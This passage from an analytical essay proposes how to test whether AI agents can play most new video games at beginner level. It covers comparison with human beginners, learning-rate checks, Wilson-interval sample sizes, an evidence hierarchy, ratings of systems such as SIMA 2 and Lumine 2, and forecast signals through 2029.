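A more reasonable requirement is that the agent do better than at least three of the 12 beginners. A thirteenth beginner would manage that 10 times in 13, or 77% of the time. The organisers can check this by recruiting an extra person for each game and scoring them the same way as the agent. They should also count only one attempt by the agent in each game, chosen in advance, to avoid the problem with best-of-five results.

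### Measuring improvement

The agent must also learn at least about a tenth as fast as humans do. To measure this, everyone plays the first half hour of the game, practises, then starts a new save and plays the first half hour again. The new save is important in role-playing games, where a character's better equipment can raise the score even if the player hasn't improved.

Suppose the beginners typically reach 4 milestones in their first half hour and 8 after two hours of practice. They have doubled their score in two hours, so the factor of ten gives the agent

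2 hours × 10 = 20 hours

of practice to reach 8 milestones. The organisers could test it after 2, 5, 10 and 20 hours. An agent that first passes at the 10-hour test has learned at no less than a fifth of the human rate, which is comfortably within the limit.

The target has to be the beginners' later score, because an agent that improves from 1 milestone to 2 has also doubled its score but still can't play. An agent that reaches 8 milestones in its first half hour and then stays there plays better than a beginner but hasn't shown that it can improve, so it needs a harder target, such as the score people reach after ten hours.

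All 20 hours must be unpaused play by one copy of the agent. Otherwise a developer could run a thousand copies and combine their notes. At the end, the organisers can delete the agent's notes and history, undo any changes to its weights, and have it play the opening again. If its score stays just as high, the earlier improvement was probably luck. An agent can also improve on a replayed opening by memorising a sequence of button presses, so games with random levels measure learning better.

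The playing would be fairly cheap. Having twelve people play each of 50 games for three hours would take 1,800 hours, or $36,000 at $20 an hour. The agent would need roughly 1,100 hours. GPT-6 Astra's 24-hour Portal run would have cost $571 at list prices, so 1,100 hours at that rate would cost about $26,000. Writing milestone lists for 50 new games and getting each game to run reliably might well cost more.

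### How many games are enough

A game counts as a success only if the agent passes both parts, the comparison with beginners and the learning test. Suppose it succeeds in 32 of 50 games, or 64%. A different draw might have given 29 or 36, so the organisers need a range of true success rates that would fit the result. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate one. If *p* is the share of successes and *n* the number of games, the ends of the interval are

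[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. In this case:

(0.678 ± 0.138) / 1.077 ≈ 0.50 and 0.76

The exact lower end is 50.1%, so 32 successes barely support the claim that the agent can play over half of such games. With 31, the lower end drops to 48%. The share required falls as the sample grows:

| Games in the sample | Successes needed for a lower end above 50% | Share |
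|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90% |
| 20 | 15 | 75% |
| 50 | 32 | 64% |
| 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 200 | 114 | 57% |

A good agent can easily fail a test of only 50 games. An agent that could play 64% of all eligible games would reach the required 32 successes only about 56% of the time. With 200 games, the same agent would reach the required 114 about 98% of the time. A result of 28 out of 50 would therefore be inconclusive but still useful. A forecaster who began by treating every success rate as equally likely should then think it about 80% likely that the true rate is above half.

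The total can also hide a serious weakness. An agent could get 32 successes by succeeding in 32 of the 35 games in seven genres and failing all 15 strategy games, shooters and simulations. That would satisfy "over 50% of the time" but hardly "a wide variety". The organisers should publish the results for each genre, although five games are too few for a firm conclusion about any one genre. An agent that failed all five could still have a true success rate as high as 43% in that genre.

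### The 100 most popular games

Julian Togelius and his colleagues propose a much harder test. An agent must be able to play "any game of the top 100" on Steam or the iOS App Store after the same playing time a human (NYU says a skilled human) would need. Popular Science adds that the agent must not have trained on any of those games.

| | Top-100 proposal | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Games | The most popular, whatever their age | New games with a minimum audience, drawn within genres |
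| Games the agent must play | All 100 | Enough of 50 to support "over half" |
| Learning time | About the same as a person's | Up to ten times a beginner's |
| Earlier exposure | None | None to the game itself |

The top-100 list is useful because it consists of games people choose to play, and it avoids sampling error because the agent plays every game on it. But requiring success at "any game" leaves almost no room for failure. An agent with a 99% chance of succeeding in each game would get through all 100 only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), so it could fail this test and still easily meet Alexander's definition.

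Excluding earlier exposure would be even harder, because language models have probably read guides to most popular games. A practical compromise would be to test the agent on the most popular games released since its training ended. This would keep the proposal's emphasis on games people like without requiring a language model that has never read about older games such as Minecraft.

Togelius and his colleagues call their standard a challenge "we are nowhere near solving and not even seriously attempting". That is fair if a system must play all 100 games at a human pace, but less clearly so if it only needs to reach beginner level in just over half of them.

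### From a demonstration to a replication

Until someone runs such a test, forecasters will have to rely on weaker evidence. The main kinds, from weakest to strongest, are:

| Evidence | Example | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A chosen demonstration | SIMA 2 finding landmarks in worlds made by Genie 3 | The developer showed the best attempts |
| A finished famous game | Fable 5 in Pokémon FireRed | The model had read guides, or the harness did part of the work |
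| New content in a trained game | Lumine 2 in Phantom Liberty | The old controls and rules still applied |
| A held-out game | SIMA 2 in ASKA | The game resembled those in training |
| A random sample | None with beginners and a running clock | The harness, pass mark or choice of catalogue favoured the agent |
| An independent replication | None | Both teams used the same flawed rules |

A demonstration is weak evidence when the developer decides what to show. One good video could come from an agent that succeeds once in 50 attempts or from one that nearly always succeeds.

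New content is a better test than a famous game because a developer can at least exclude it from training, but doing well on it isn't enough to show transfer to other games.

The order isn't strict. A model that finishes a famous game from screenshots alone, on a public stream that includes all its failures, can provide better evidence than an agent whose developer reports its best run in one held-out game. A replication adds most when the second team draws its own games, recruits its own beginners and writes its own milestones. Rerunning the same 50 games can reveal an error or a lucky run, but not an unrepresentative sample.

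### Where current systems stand

The table below compares four kinds of system with the clauses of Alexander's definition. "Frontier models" are the most capable general-purpose models, such as GPT-6 Astra. The last row is a condition of the proposed test, not of the definition.

| Clause | NitroGen | SIMA 2 | Lumine 2 | Frontier models with a harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays a wide variety of games | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
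| Connects to a new game within days | Partly met | Met | Met | Partly met |
| Plays without practice on that game | Untested | Met | Met | Met |
| Matches an unpractised amateur | Untested | Partly met | Untested | Partly met |
| Improves within a factor of ten | Untested | Untested | Untested | Partly met |
| Succeeds in over half of a random sample | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
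| Plays with the clock running | Untested | Met | Met | Partly met |

"Met" in the row on practice means that the developers tested the system on unfamiliar games, whatever the result. NitroGen is "untested" there because its evaluation games weren't held out and its transfer experiment included training on the new game. It would almost certainly fail the improvement clause, since it takes a single frame as input and keeps no record of what has happened.

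SIMA 2 and Lumine 2 are rated "met" for connection because their screen, keyboard and mouse interface also worked in games outside their training. Of the three specially trained agents here, only SIMA 2 has a published comparison with beginners in unfamiliar games, and it approached their level without reaching it. Lumine 2's developers report hours of progress in such games but give no human scores for comparison.

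The marks for frontier models on beginner level and improvement depend mostly on ARC-AGI-3, where nothing moves until the model acts. These models succeed in some live browser games but do badly in harder real-time tasks. Their column has also changed the fastest. NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* quotes Togelius's verdict after he updated his group's game benchmark for language models: "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them." That verdict no longer fits the leading models, several of which have near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3.

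The best marks in different columns don't add up to one system that meets every clause.

### What to watch through 2029

The easiest informative test could be run in 2027. Lumine 2's weights are public, so an outside team could try it on 20 new games that its developers didn't choose, including several strategy games and simulations. Even ten or eleven successes would be impressive, although it would take 15 to support the claim that Lumine 2 succeeds at over half of such games.

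Another useful sign is the ratio of an agent's score when the game keeps running while it thinks to its score when the game pauses. In the hard minigames from Aggarwal and Welleck, Astra's ratio was 9/75, or 0.12. In AutoPILOT's browser games, GPT-6.1 Sol's was 80.0/82.9, or 0.97. If an agent had a decent paused score and a ratio above about 0.8 in unfamiliar shooters and driving games, that would mean slow thinking was no longer the main obstacle in those games.

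Learning curves would be more valuable than another example of an agent finishing a game's story. A developer could publish an agent's scores after 1, 5 and 20 hours in several unseen games, alongside scores from human beginners. If the agent's scores rose steadily with its notes but not without them, that would be direct evidence for the improvement clause, which currently has the least support.

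Game studios could also provide better tests. Moufarek and Bolton say that Google DeepMind is working with developers on prototypes of new gameplay, and a studio's unfinished games are ideal for testing because nobody has published a guide to them. Good results across many such games would be evidence of broad competence, while success in EVE Online alone would show only that an agent can plan over long periods in one game.

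Someone may run a full random-sample test by 2028 or 2029. Even if the test comes after Alexander's deadline of 1 January 2028, it could help decide whether a suitable system existed before then, provided the testers use weights and a harness from before the deadline. Every game released after the deadline would be new to that system. Older models with open weights are easy to test this way, but a company can withdraw an older commercial model before anyone tests it.

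Several results should lower the forecast:

- Agents keep finishing famous games while their scores in new ones stay flat. This would suggest that guides and better harnesses explain most of the progress.
- An agent does well on one random sample and much worse on a fresh draw from the same catalogue, which would point to tuning on the first set or a lucky draw.
- The strongest models of late 2027 still lose most of their score in shooters and driving games when the clock runs, even if they can write their own control programs.
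- Agents start at beginner level but hardly improve in 20 hours. They would then fail Alexander's definition however many games they could start.
- Success in unseen games depends almost entirely on how closely they resemble the training games. More recordings would then help with popular genres but leave strategy games and flight simulators largely unsolved.

If nobody has published a random-sample test by the end of 2027, the probability that the Manifold question resolves "yes" should fall more than the probability that a capable system exists.
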